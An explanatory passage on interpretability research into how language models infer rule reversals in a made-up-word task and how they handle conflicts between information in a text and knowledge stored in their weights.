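One piece of evidence can also change many answers at once. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, people and language models learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to four made-up words, including "baf" and "teq". They received $5 or $25 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. At unannounced points, the correct answers to all four words reversed. After one mistake on "baf", someone who has worked out that there are two sets of answers can immediately change their answer to "teq", while someone who has learned each answer separately must make a mistake on every word.

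The researchers classified a session as showing inference if answers on the first trial after such a mistake were correct more often than chance. In these sessions, accuracy on that trial was above 90% for people and about 80% for models. These figures are high partly because the researchers used the same trial to select the sessions. The share of sessions that qualified is more informative. It was only 16.2% for the open base models, and much higher for people and larger models.

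The model seemed to represent the rule more separately from the words in sessions with inference than in the others. If the two are represented separately, changing the rule should shift the activations for "baf" and "teq" in parallel directions. On a scale where 1 means fully parallel, these shifts scored 0.495 in sessions with inference and 0.407 in the others. A classifier that learned to distinguish the rules from some words also did better on different words in sessions with inference (0.850 compared with 0.754). The identity of the word could be read almost perfectly from the activations in both kinds of session.

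This would make updating efficient, because a single shift along the rule's direction would change the answers to all four words. The difference is modest, though, and may partly reflect differences between models. Larger models infer the switch more often, and their activations distinguish the rules more clearly.

Training experiments give better evidence. Fine-tuning the models on sequences from the same task with other words and orders raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the vectors more parallel. The researchers then trained the base models only to make the vectors for the rule, the response and the reward more parallel, without training them to predict the sequences, and the share rose to 43.2%. Applying this constraint to the higher layers raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, while applying it to the lower layers had little effect.

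The result suggests that the geometry helps the models infer the switch. But the training used labels for which rule was in force to calculate the vectors, so it may have helped by teaching the models to identify the rule, whether or not the vectors were parallel. Training with a constraint that separates the rules equally well without making the vectors parallel would help distinguish these explanations.

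### When the text contradicts what the model learned

When a text overwrites a value, the prompt contains both the old answer and the new one. A value in the text can also conflict with one stored in the model's weights, as when a document reports that a footballer has joined a new club. The old club may not appear in the text. Because the weights supply it, shifting attention away from an earlier token can't remove its influence, though attending more strongly to the new club might outweigh it.

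The redefined week is a conflict of this kind. In Gemma-31B, the representation at the day's name still followed the stored order, but the model answered one-step questions using the order stated in the text. So it again kept both orders and resolved the conflict late.

A stated value can therefore determine the answer when the model can copy the answer from the text, such as the next day in the new week. Models are less reliable when they have to calculate with the value, as the results on multi-step questions and disguised block puzzles showed. An instruction to ignore stored information, such as one to assume an earlier date, gives the model no information to use instead.

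To measure how much the stored value adds to the difficulty, researchers could tell a model that a famous footballer has moved from Madrid to Turin and then tell it the same about an invented one. Both texts would contain the same old and new values, but the model could have a stored club only for the famous player. If the model answered "Madrid" more often for a player it had learned to associate with Madrid, the difference would measure the effect of the stored value on top of interference from the text.
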